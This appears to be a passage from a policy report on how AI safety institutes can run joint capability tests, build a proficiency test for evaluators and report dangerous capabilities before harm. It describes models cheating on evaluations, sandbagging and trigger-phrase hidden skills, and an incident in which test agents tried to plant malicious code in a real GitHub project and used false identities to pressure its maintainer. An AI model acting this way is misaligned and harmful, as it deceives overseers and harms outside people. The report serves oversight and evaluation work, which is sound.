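Cheating belongs on the list because models now find answers online or exploit faults in the test software. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

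Of these fields, the elicitation record is the main one that an institute might have to withhold.

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated benchmarks. Both texts are voluntary. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of the guidance in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network covered the first two and left out the interpretation of results. Its document still cites the initial public draft.

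Members agreed at their San Diego meeting that report templates are useful but reached no consensus on how flexible to make them, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There is a good case for a fixed list of fields in reports on chemical and biological tests, because a foreign reader who cannot see the questions has little else with which to interpret the results.

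The best practice document is also limited to automated evaluations that somebody else has already written. It excludes safeguard tests, agent tasks, expert assessment and uplift studies. In biology and chemistry, this leaves only the question benchmarks.

Following some of its advice would also make the score from a small private test less precise. The Network warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, because that would inflate the result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, though it says the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage. With 100 private biology questions, the score would be based on about 25. A model that got 60% of those right would have a 95% interval of roughly ±19 points, compared with ±10 for the full set. Institutes could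 avoid this problem by tuning on one country's questions and reporting scores on another's.

An average score also hides how reliable a model is. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the American draft from Princeton University, argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and asks NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. Two models can both average 50% when one solves the same half of the questions every time and the other solves each question on half of its attempts. With ten attempts per question, the first still solves half of the questions, while the second solves almost all of them. This difference matters for a persistent user, so institutes should exchange results for each attempt and not just the average.

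### The Network's three joint exercises

The Network has run three joint exercises, and none of them tested a capability relevant to biological or chemical weapons.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Size | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore ran the tests, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages |
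| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 6,000 newly translated prompts and more than 130,000 cyber attempts | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks, cyber |
| Agents, July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Two models as agents and two as judges, plus two for cyber, all unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus two cyber benchmarks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyber |

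The pilot's general knowledge test includes school and university biology and chemistry among its 57 subjects, but it is an academic exam and a poor measure of the potential for misuse.

In the pilot, Singapore's institute initially scored 89.9% on the maths questions, while the UK scored 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

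The remaining gap between the UK and the US is 1.6 points. The benchmark has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.5 or 0.6 points, and the difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 if the scores were independent. The true figure is smaller because both institutes asked the same questions. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and some difference in method probably remained after the debugging.

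Each institute chose its own prompts for the reading test. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's, on a scale that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of right answers it found. A government that received only the British score would have thought the model clearly weaker than a government that received the American score did.

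The second exercise was larger. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), it aimed to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore ran the multilingual tests in ten languages, and specialists in each country checked the automated judges' scores.

The automated marks looked fairly consistent across languages, but human reviewers found them less reliable than they looked, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Reviewers also disagreed with one another despite detailed marking guides. The cyber part went more smoothly than the pilot because members agreed on prompts beforehand and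 all used UK AISI's Inspect software.

The third exercise was the largest. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cyber, led by the UK. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Institutes translated the tasks and the agents' simulated software tools, then marked each agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Averaged across languages, the larger model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the smaller one on about 23%.

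With 156 tasks and a single run, a score of 46% in one language has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The institutes acknowledged the small sample and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact rates.

In marking the tests, human annotators disagreed with one judge model on about 23% of cases and with the other on about 28%, and the judge models were usually more lenient. Some disagreements were about the task itself. For example, institutes found it hard to agree on whether an agent has done anything wrong if it sends personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Evaluators of biological tasks would face the same difficulty when deciding whether a partly correct plan counts as dangerous help.

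For the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the same two benchmarks and then varied different settings. One model got worse as the sampling temperature rose, and the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on the agents' output, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), added almost no successes. Faults in the virtual computers affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

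The finding about the limit was soon out of date. By 2026, UK AISI had reported that recent models need large budgets to show what they can do in cyber tasks, and that raising the limit changes how fast the leading models seem to improve. Institutes that had made the 2025 limit a permanent standard would now be underestimating the best models.

UK AISI's published updates to late October 2026 include no later joint exercise. The Network spent that period on its best practice document.

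The pilot succeeded because the teams could read one another's transcripts. With biological or chemical questions, the transcripts might contain information the institutes have to keep secret, so only staff with permission to read them could do the same kind of debugging. Members have therefore learned a lot about method from the exercises, but they have not tried it on biological or chemical questions, where sharing is hardest.

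### What Britain and America tested together

The published joint work on biology came from the American and British institutes, which had a closer relationship. In November 2024 they reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release for biological, cyber and software capabilities. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety* reported that the model scored below human experts on questions about biological research, but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. The verdict "below expert level" therefore depended on whether the model had tools, a detail that a short summary could easily omit.

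The institutes also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, but said the comparison was only meant to help interpret the results. In December 2024 they published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1. Both evaluated models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly as proof that two governments could test models' biological capabilities together and publish something about it.

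Their next published joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber capability. It appeared on 23 July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. American officials had reportedly told CAISI a month before the evaluation appeared to stop publishing its assessments, but that instruction evidently had exceptions or did not last.

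The assessment gives many of the fields that a foreign reader needs. The institutes tested American closed models with their safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens, and the two best models did so in six and seven.

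With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would still show a gap as large as one success against six about 6% of the time. The average number of steps is a better guide, and it shows a large difference. The institutes also warned that Kimi K3's overall cyber score was less certain than the others because they had estimated it from a single benchmark.

A joint biology result would have been especially useful for this model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. The two institutes may have tested its biological capabilities privately, but they published no biology results with the cyber results.

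### How chemical laboratories qualify

Chemists have a long-running system for comparing laboratories on dangerous material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a government that dislikes an inspection's result has every reason to attack the laboratory. The Convention therefore requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site. Laboratories earn and keep this status through proficiency tests, which the OPCW has run since 1996, normally twice a year. A round has five stages:

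1. An experienced laboratory prepares the samples. It adds small amounts of chemicals relevant to the Convention to ordinary material, such as soil or water, and also prepares blanks without them.
2. The participants receive matching sets of samples and a short fictional account of where they came from. They do not know which chemicals the samples contain, or how many.
3. Each laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals and submit its evidence. It must support every identification with at least two different analytical techniques that agree.
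4. A second experienced laboratory checks the reports against the known contents. Participants can comment on a draft evaluation before the results become final.
5. The OPCW grades the laboratories. A laboratory that identifies everything with adequate evidence gets an A, and one that misses chemicals gets a lower grade. Reporting a relevant chemical that is not there means failing the round.

To be designated, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and at least two As and a B in its last three tests. It must then keep taking part in the tests, and the OPCW can suspend it if its grades fall. The laboratories that prepare and evaluate a test know the answers, so they are graded on how well they do those jobs.

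Rival states accept this test. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all held designation without having to show one another how their governments handle chemical weapons intelligence. The test measures whether a laboratory finds what is in the sample, and laboratories can choose their own equipment and much of their method.

### Nuclear forensics exercises

Nuclear forensics seeks to identify seized radioactive material and where it might have come from. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, an informal association of scientists, police and officials that dates from the mid-1990s, compares laboratories through exercises now called Collaborative Materials Exercises. Participation is voluntary, and laboratories are not graded.

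In the fourth exercise, in 2014, laboratories from 16 countries or international organisations received three samples of low-enriched uranium oxide. They also received a fictional case of illicit trafficking, with questions from investigators about whether the samples were connected. The laboratories followed the group's standard timetable, reporting first after 24 hours, again after a week and in full after two months. An investigator deciding whether to hold a suspect cannot wait two months, so the early reports test what a laboratory can responsibly say on incomplete evidence.

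Participants then met to compare their findings, and the organisers published the lessons without revealing which laboratory produced which result. The laboratories had used more than 30 techniques, ten of them new to the exercises. An ungraded exercise suits a field where experts still disagree about the best methods, because a laboratory can try something new without risking its status.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

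No such test exists for institutes, but they could build one from harmless material. A coordinator could make six copies of an open-weight model and train three of them to do something the original can't, such as translate an invented language, but to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. The other three would get similar training that doesn't teach the skill. Each institute would receive all six copies under code names, along with a list of 20 skills that the coordinator might have planted, much as chemists know which families of chemicals the Convention covers.

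The institutes would report which models had a hidden skill, how well each performed, and all the fields a normal evaluation report requires. As in the OPCW's tests, they would need two kinds of evidence for each finding, such as a prompt that brings out the skill and a short period of further training that restores it. Reports after a day, a week and two months would show how much an institute misses when it works in a hurry. This matters because a public assessment may come soon after a model's release, as Kimi K3's did after a week.

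One round would not separate good evaluators from poor ones very well. An institute with a 90% chance of finding each planted skill would find all three 73% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would do so 22% of the time. If institutes instead needed at least two perfect rounds out of three, a rule modelled on the OPCW's, the stronger one would qualify 82% of the time and the weaker one 12%. These figures ignore false alarms.

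Joint AI tests should score errors differently from the OPCW's tests, which penalise false positives severely. That makes sense for the OPCW, because a wrong identification could support a false accusation against a state. When an institute wrongly reports a dangerous ability in a model, the usual result is a delayed release or an unnecessary filter. Missing a real ability could do more harm, so an AI test should penalise misses at least as heavily as false positives.

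Researchers already have much of the technique needed for a proficiency test. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish these models from ordinary weak ones. Further training consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, which made false alarms likely. A proficiency test of this kind would therefore be hard enough to show differences in skill between institutes.

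A second test could check whether institutes mark answers the same way. The coordinator would send every institute the same 200 AI answers to harmless laboratory questions and ask which were good enough to follow. The agreement rate would need to be corrected for chance. If two institutes each accept 70% of the answers, they would agree on 58% by chance alone, so actual agreement of 80% is only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

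### Where the analogy fails

A competent chemist can establish that a chemical sample contains nothing relevant beyond what the preparing laboratory put in it, but nobody can rule out unplanted skills in a language model with the same certainty. An institute that reports such a skill in a control model might have made a mistake, or it might have found a real ability that the coordinator didn't know about. The coordinator would have to check these reports before counting them as false alarms.

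Planted skills may also be unlike natural ones. Methods that draw out a skill from a model trained to show it only when given a certain phrase may not work on a model with scattered knowledge of virology. Evaluators could become very good at finding planted skills without getting better at measuring natural ones. Changing the hiding method each round would reduce this problem but not remove it.

A harmless test also fails to measure specialist judgement. OPCW laboratories practise on the chemicals of concern or closely related ones, while AI evaluators would practise on invented languages. An institute with excellent engineers and no biologist could pass, yet fail to notice that a model had given a dangerous answer. Institutes with cleared staff could add a restricted round on sensitive material, but this would exclude the members that most need to show their competence.

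The rapid change in what agents can do with a larger budget also suggests that an evaluator's grade could be out of date within months. Methods for identifying a chemical change more slowly, so a laboratory that did well last year is probably still good. Every institute would get an identical model, whereas chemists can't expect jars of soil to be identical. But because the models are identical, one institute could send the answer to another in a single message. The coordinator could give institutes models with different planted skills, though their results would then be harder to compare.

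The largest difference is what a laboratory gains by taking part. OPCW designation gives it a role under a treaty that nearly every state has joined. No treaty or law gives a qualified AI institute a comparable role, so an institute would risk a public failure for little reward. This favours starting with ungraded exercises like those in nuclear forensics. But anonymity would be harder to protect, because the Network has only ten members and anyone who knows their budgets could make a reasonable guess at which one performed worst.

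## Reporting a dangerous capability before harm occurs

Joint tests take months to arrange, but an institute that finds a dangerous capability may have only days to decide whom to tell. Suppose its testers discover that a widely used chatbot gives beginners expert help towards a weapon, and that the filter meant to prevent this does not work. Nobody has been hurt, and perhaps nobody outside the institute has noticed. Most legal duties to report AI dangers apply only after an incident, and the main voluntary channel connects only companies.

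### Four kinds of message

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage, which the affected developer normally leads.

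Like an incident report, a hazard report concerns one specific danger and is meant to get somebody to act, but the sender issues it before any harm occurs. It therefore does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

| | Information sharing | Hazard report | Incident report | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a worrying test result, before harm | After the event, by a deadline | During and after the event |
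| From whom to whom | Among all participants | From the finder to anyone who can lower the risk | Usually from a company to an authority | Among those repairing the damage |
| Purpose | Learning | Preventing a particular harm | Telling an authority what happened | Containing the harm and recovering |
| School example | Schools compare notes on homework assistants | "This assistant gives out next week's exam answers" | "Pupils obtained the answers on Tuesday" | The school withdraws the paper and writes another |

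The Forum wants near misses and other early signs reported mostly through voluntary channels. It argues that broad legal triggers for reporting would bury serious reports among trivial ones and discourage companies from mentioning early signs. This worry is reasonable, though the Forum's own members would have to file the reports. It applies best to minor signals, and less to a confirmed ability to help with a mass-casualty weapon, which is serious even if nobody has used it.

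### What companies tell one another

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share such warnings among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that attackers could exploit, such as jailbreaks, which get a model past its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A company might share information about a likely attacker.
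- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, including help with chemical or biological weapons.

A warning in the last category is close to a hazard report. Recipients may use what they learn for nine safety or security purposes: threat detection, safe development, incident response, evaluations, safeguards, research, internal guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. These limits make it easier for a company to admit a weakness to its competitors. However, warning a government is not one of the nine purposes, so a company that learned of a danger from a competitor would probably need that competitor's consent before telling an institute.

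The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. The update doesn't give the number of warnings or the time between discovery and notice, so outsiders cannot tell whether a serious biological warning has ever gone through the system, or how quickly one would.

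The May brief names six participating firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, though the Forum plans to bring in other companies. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop that month, states that the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Individual companies brief governments, but the Forum has not announced a regular way to pass its members' warnings to any institute.

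### Laws that wait for an incident

Three sets of rules require developers to report incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient pass the report abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within the EU, yes. Outside it, confidential material may go to regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |
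| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | The law names only state bodies and the US federal government |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", defined in the same way | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Unclear. The office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which the law does not define |

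The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except where an evaluation was designed to elicit the deception.

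The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in creating a chemical or biological weapon. But a company that finds this capability in a test has no duty to report it as an incident until harm results. The legislature's findings describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, so the definition of an incident is narrower than the stated purpose. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are almost identical.

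Large developers must also send both states summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries cover risks from internal use of a company's models, such as a model evading oversight, so they may leave out a finding about misuse by the public. California also requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments when they release a model, but lets them redact details to protect public safety or national security. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies have no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger.

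The EU has a better route for reporting early findings. Developers that sign its code must submit a report on a model's risks before release and update it as those risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A dangerous capability found in testing belongs in that report, so the AI Office could learn of it before an incident.

The EU's incident rules are less useful for this purpose. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the deadlines run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks and complete it within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses, which the code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not, enter the report only as background to an actual incident. The Commission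 nevertheless wants providers to track early signals continuously, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Earlier American drafts came closer to covering hazards. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* records that the California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. The listed events included the critical failure of technical controls, so a broken filter might have qualified even if no one was hurt. The New York State Senate passed a similar definition in the original RAISE Act, but the amended version signed in March 2026 replaced it. Even the older wording required an event. A 72-hour deadline is hard to apply to an ability that a model has had since training, because there is no obvious date to count from.

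Most biological AI models fall outside the two state laws, which cover general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training ESM3 took only about 10²⁴. None of the three sets of rules requires an institute to report what it finds.

A foreign institute is therefore unlikely to receive much information through these laws. California and New York will produce anonymized, aggregated summaries of incidents each year, starting in 2027 for California and 2028 for New York. These could reveal trends but would be of little use as warnings. Under Article 78(4) of the EU AI Act, the confidentiality rules do not affect the circulation of warnings, including across borders. This provision probably refers mainly to cooperation within the EU, but the AI Office could cite it when drafting an arrangement with an institute elsewhere.

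### What a hazard report could contain

No institute has published a form for warning others about a chemical or biological capability. The proposed form below has eight fields, illustrated with the school homework assistant that gives away exam answers.

| Field | What the sender writes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected models | Exact versions, where people can use them, and known modified copies | "Version 3.2, on the website and in the phone app" |
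| Capability | What the model can do and for whom, in general terms | "Gives pupils the answers to future exams" |
| Confidence | A probability and the main reason for doubt | "About 80%. The answers might come from an old paper" |
| Reproduction | Who else tested it, by what method, and what they found | "A second school got the same result with its own questions" |
| Mitigation status | None, under way, or repaired and retested, with dates | "The supplier is testing a repair, due on Friday" |
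| Handling | Who may read the report and whether they may forward it | "Head teachers only. Do not forward" |
| Expiry | The date on which the report lapses unless the sender renews it | "30 June, after the exams" |
| Requested action | What the recipient should do, and by when | "Check today whether your school uses version 3.2" |

A pupil who learned that the assistant fails when pupils write in Welsh could use this the same evening, so the example leaves out that detail, which only the supplier needs. The sender of a biological report would likewise describe the capability as, say, "troubleshooting advanced laboratory work at expert level" and leave out the organism and the procedure.

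The last field addresses one of the Forum's complaints, that badly designed sharing gives recipients information without context or clear relevance to their decisions. A ministry that receives a vague warning about a model may do nothing or ban the model, and the sender may have wanted neither.

Cybersecurity teams already use a standard set of handling marks called the Traffic Light Protocol. A message marked red is for the named recipients only, while one marked amber may be shared with people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. Institutes could adopt these marks instead of negotiating new ones, though both countries' classification rules would still apply.

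An expiry date forces the sender to recheck the warning. Developers change their models often, and a report on a version that nobody can use any more would only damage the company's reputation. Ninety days would be a reasonable first period, since many security researchers give software companies about that long to repair a flaw before publishing it. Expiry should end the request for action and start a review, but it should not automatically make the report public.

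### Why a second test matters so much

The confidence and reproduction fields are closely related. Suppose 5 of every 100 models an institute tests have a dangerous capability, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, it would flag on average 4.5 that have the capability and 9.5 that don't, so a flag would be correct only 32% of the time.

If a second institute runs a test of the same quality and also raises the alarm, the probability rises to 81%. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls back to the original 5%. These figures assume that the two tests are independent. If both institutes use the same faulty marking software, and 60% of the first institute's false alarms recur as a result, two alarms raise the probability to only about 42%.

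The second institute should therefore write its own questions where it can. This also spares the first institute from sending its most dangerous material abroad. The first institute can name the model, the settings and the general field, and let its partner look for the problem itself. If the partner finds nothing, the two can decide whether to share the original test. But the partner may be unable to find a safeguard failure without the exact method, which the first institute would have to send through a secure channel.

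### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose that Canada's institute finds that a popular closed chatbot gives expert-level help with dangerous laboratory work, because its filter fails in one particular setting. The report might then take the following course:

1. On day 0, the testers save their records and look for mundane explanations, such as an account on which the developer had switched the filter off. They repeat the result and limit the details to the few colleagues who need them.
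2. On day 1, they ask Japan's institute to confirm the finding within 48 hours. The Japanese team writes its own questions and receives the filter setting through a secure channel. It gets the same result.
3. On day 3, the Canadians send the developer everything it needs to repair the filter, including the transcripts. They ask for a repair date and whether the company's other models use the same filter.
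4. On day 4, named contacts at the other institutes in the Network receive the eight fields, marked red, without the transcripts or the setting. They check whether their governments use the chatbot and test similar filters on other models.
5. On day 20, the developer installs a repair. Both institutes test it again, and the Canadians change the mitigation status for everyone who received the notice.
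6. On day 90, the report expires. The Canadians publish a short account of what kind of safeguard failed, how long the repair took and what other evaluators should check, but leave out the method.

The order of the third and fourth steps keeps the developer from learning about its own flaw through a foreign ministry. Waiting for confirmation before telling the developer is harder to justify. If the chatbot is already in public use and the flaw is easy to find, the developer should get, on day 0, a report marked as unconfirmed, because only the developer can repair the filter. A private false alarm would take up a few hours of its engineers' time.

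If Japan's institute has not replied by day 3, the report should go ahead as unconfirmed. Otherwise an overworked partner could delay a warning indefinitely. A developer that ignores the notice or keeps postponing its repair should not be able to delay the warning either. The institutes cannot force the developer to act, but they can tell partners that no repair is coming. At day 90 they can consider a public warning that names the model but omits the method.

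None of these steps would start the 15-day period in SB 53 or the 72-hour period in the RAISE Act, because nobody has been harmed. If the institute later learned that someone had used the flaw to hurt people, the developer would also have to file incident reports. The records from day 0 would then be useful because they would show when each party knew about the flaw.

### Models that nobody can recall

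The route above depends on the developer being able to repair its model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains why this fails for open-weight models. The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Some users remove the safeguards deliberately, and others sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt a model to another purpose. Licence terms that forbid misuse are difficult to enforce.

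A hazard report about such a model would need different entries in several fields. The affected models include every modified copy, and the sender cannot list them all. The mitigation status may permanently be "none possible in the model". The developer can stop distributing the weights, warn users and hold back its next version, and websites that host the weights can remove them, but people who have already downloaded the weights will still have them. Most of the useful action then has to come from others, such as the companies that screen DNA orders and the authorities that control precursor chemicals.

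Deciding whether to publish is also harder for an open-weight model. With a closed model, secrecy protects the public until the developer fixes the problem. A developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that others already hold, so a public warning tells attackers about a file they can still obtain. But if the finding stayed secret permanently, universities and companies would keep offering the model to users without knowing about the danger. The institute could reasonably warn hosting sites and DNA suppliers privately first, then publish once other available models have the same capability and the warning no longer points attackers to one model.

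The best time to report a dangerous capability is before the model's weights are public. For Kimi K3, this window was the 11 days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. An institute following the timetable above could have told the developer on day 3 and partners on day 4, leaving about a week to argue for a delay. A two-month evaluation would have ended long after the planned release. When a developer publishes the weights on the first day, only testing before release can help, and many developers have no agreement with any institute.

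Özcan and colleagues found no commonly accepted standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to release openly. One company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another openly releases a very similar one. A hazard report cannot supply the missing standard, but the second company could learn from it what the first one found.

Reports on closed models also give early warning about open ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and that the gap would shrink. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments could have as little as five months, and perhaps less now, before anyone can download a model with a similar one. That may be enough time to tighten DNA screening if the finding reaches the people responsible for it.

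### The costs of reporting and of staying silent

An institute that waits for certainty will raise fewer false alarms and give more late warnings. A simple rule helps to set the balance. Let p be the probability that the alarm is correct, B the net benefit of a correct warning and C the cost of a false one. Warning is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

A false private notice might do 1 unit of harm and a timely, correct one might prevent 20, so the institute should send one when the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 5%. A public warning does less good, because it also alerts attackers, and does more damage if it is wrong. If a correct one prevents 10 units of harm and a false one causes 20, the threshold is 67%. In the earlier example, the alarm had a 32% chance of being right after the first test and an 81% chance after the second test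 confirmed it. The institute should therefore send a private notice after the first test and consider a public warning only after the second. The harm figures are invented, but the private threshold stays low as long as a missed danger is much worse than a few wasted days.

The formula treats each alarm separately, but partners will judge each notice in light of earlier ones. If the institute sent a notice after every first alarm, two thirds would be false, and recipients might start to ignore them. It would help to mark early notices as unconfirmed and to require the sender to formally withdraw every mistaken one and tell the same recipients why. The institutes could publish how many notices they had withdrawn each year without naming the models.

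Developers have legal reasons to avoid written warnings. A hazard report is a record that the company knew of a danger, and an injured person's lawyer would seek it in a lawsuit. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that received a credible report and then published a reassuring summary would risk violating the law. The Forum similarly warns that companies would share less if taking part in voluntary sharing could create a duty to report.

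Some existing protections could serve as models:

- California and New York exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public-records laws. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) extends the exemption to reports that the state office passes to another government body. New York cannot bind a foreign government, however, so an institute abroad would apply its own law. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential information from another state, subject to a public interest test.
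- The Forum's list of permitted uses keeps a warning about a flaw from becoming sales material. Institutes could add that recipients will not use a voluntary notice by itself as grounds for a fine. This should protect only the notice, because otherwise a company could report a danger, leave it unrepaired and claim immunity.
- The EU code lists, among features of a healthy risk culture, that companies do not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

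The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. A private laboratory that tests models under contract could lose the contract for warning a government. Its contract should therefore name the authorities it may contact without the developer's permission. A developer cannot dismiss a national institute as easily, but it can withdraw the institute's early access to models.

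Developers are most likely to object that warnings could leak and cause commercial damage. A leaked warning could drive away a company's customers even if it is false, and a correct one could lead attackers to the flaw. An institute can reduce the risk of attack by leaving the method out of the notice to partners, and reduce the commercial damage by letting the developer attach a short reply. It could also send the notice first to the countries where people use the model most. But each restriction leaves some government uninformed, and if the dangerous capability is biological, that government might be the one that has to deal with an outbreak.

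### How UK AISI reported its own incident

Institutes can also cause incidents, and UK AISI disclosed one of its own in August 2026. It involved cyber testing rather than biology or chemistry, but such public disclosures are rare. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. An AI agent in a cyber exercise had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

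The institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would recur, because most of the actions came from one sustained episode, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

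UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to Cyber Daily. By then it had told GitHub and contacted others who were affected. The account contains much of what a good hazard report needs: the models and their configuration, the general behaviour, the state of the investigation, the remaining doubts and advice to other evaluators. In it, the institute says that it had given the agents internet access and run them with the developers' cyber filters switched off, that some of its instructions wrongly implied to the agents that the task had no permitted solution, and that it had been too slow to reconsider these risks as models improved. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

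UK AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The outside review matters because the institute investigated itself and had an interest in presenting the episode as a success of its own monitoring. The institute says it exists to find such behaviour, but that account is too favourable because the episode was an accident that a volunteer maintainer helped to contain.

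The episode would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53's definition. Nobody was injured, and the only trigger that doesn't require harm involves deceiving the developer, whereas this agent deceived members of the public. California's reporting duty also falls on developers, and a foreign government was running this test. UK AISI therefore disclosed the episode voluntarily, and did so within a week.

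A week may have been too long for other institutes to wait. UK AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations, so its counterparts could have been running the same risk. Its account mentions GitHub, the affected users, Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not mention notifying any foreign institute before publication. UK AISI could have sent its counterparts a restricted notice on 28 July and asked them to check their internet settings and recent logs, without waiting for the full investigation.

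## How states and operators report nuclear accidents and near misses

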